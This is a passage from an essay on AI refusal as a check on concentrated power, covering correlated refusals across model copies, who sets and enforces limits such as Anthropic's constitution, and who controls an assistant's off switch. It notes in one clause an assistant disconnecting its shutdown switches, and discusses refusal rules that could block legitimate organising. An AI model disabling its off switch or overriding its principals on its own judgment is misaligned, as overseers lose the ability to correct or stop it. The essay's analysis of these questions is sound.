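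The constitution proposes building AI that can refuse. This is a sensible precaution, but copies of one model are less independent than soldiers. If a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is about one in 23,000. If it needs 1,000 copies of a model that all respond alike, with the same 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance is 99 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because real soldiers influence one another and a single refusal rarely stops a coup. But a company may be able to retrain its model much faster than a general could retrain an army.

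### Who sets the limit

Limits on domination don't make anyone more capable. An unused robot dominates nobody, but Hinton's critics would have little use for it. Limits can also stop people from resisting. An AI system with a simple rule against helping anyone take power by force from a recognised government would have refused to help the Hungarian rebels of 1956. A rule against helping people join together against others could block a rent strike as well as a cartel, just as American courts once blocked a union's boycott.

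Anthropic tries to avoid such mistakes by asking whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether they remain accountable, for instance to courts and voters, and whether they are acting openly. Accountability is close to what Pettit wanted. But these questions require judgment. People under a dictatorship, for example, may have to organise in secret.

Someone also has to enforce the limit. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, sees a tension in asking Claude to act as a conscientious objector while Anthropic keeps developing more capable systems. A contributor to *Project Almira*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked who would enforce Claude's refusals if Anthropic's governance changed. A company that sets its own limits can usually change them. Giving the task to a government would help only if citizens could hold the government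 to account, and a government that controlled every AI system would be well placed to prevent that.

Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the robot obeys its owner but may not do anything that would lower total human power in the long run. This would rule out a good deal of harm, and it's less ambitious than asking a robot to maximise power. But its baseline is the present level of power, so a robot that arrived in a slave society could leave the slaves as they were. Because it relies on the same formula, it would also fail to register domination by a master who is certain not to interfere.

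Even an off switch gives power to whoever holds it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person who relies on the robot is also the one who can destroy it, but these can be different people. A landlord with the switch could shut down an assistant that was helping his 20 tenants organise. If each tenant had a switch instead, any of them could shut the assistant down for the other 19. They could agree to use the switches only after a vote, but they would have to be able to meet, trust one another to keep the agreement, and stop the assistant from disconnecting the switches before the vote was over.
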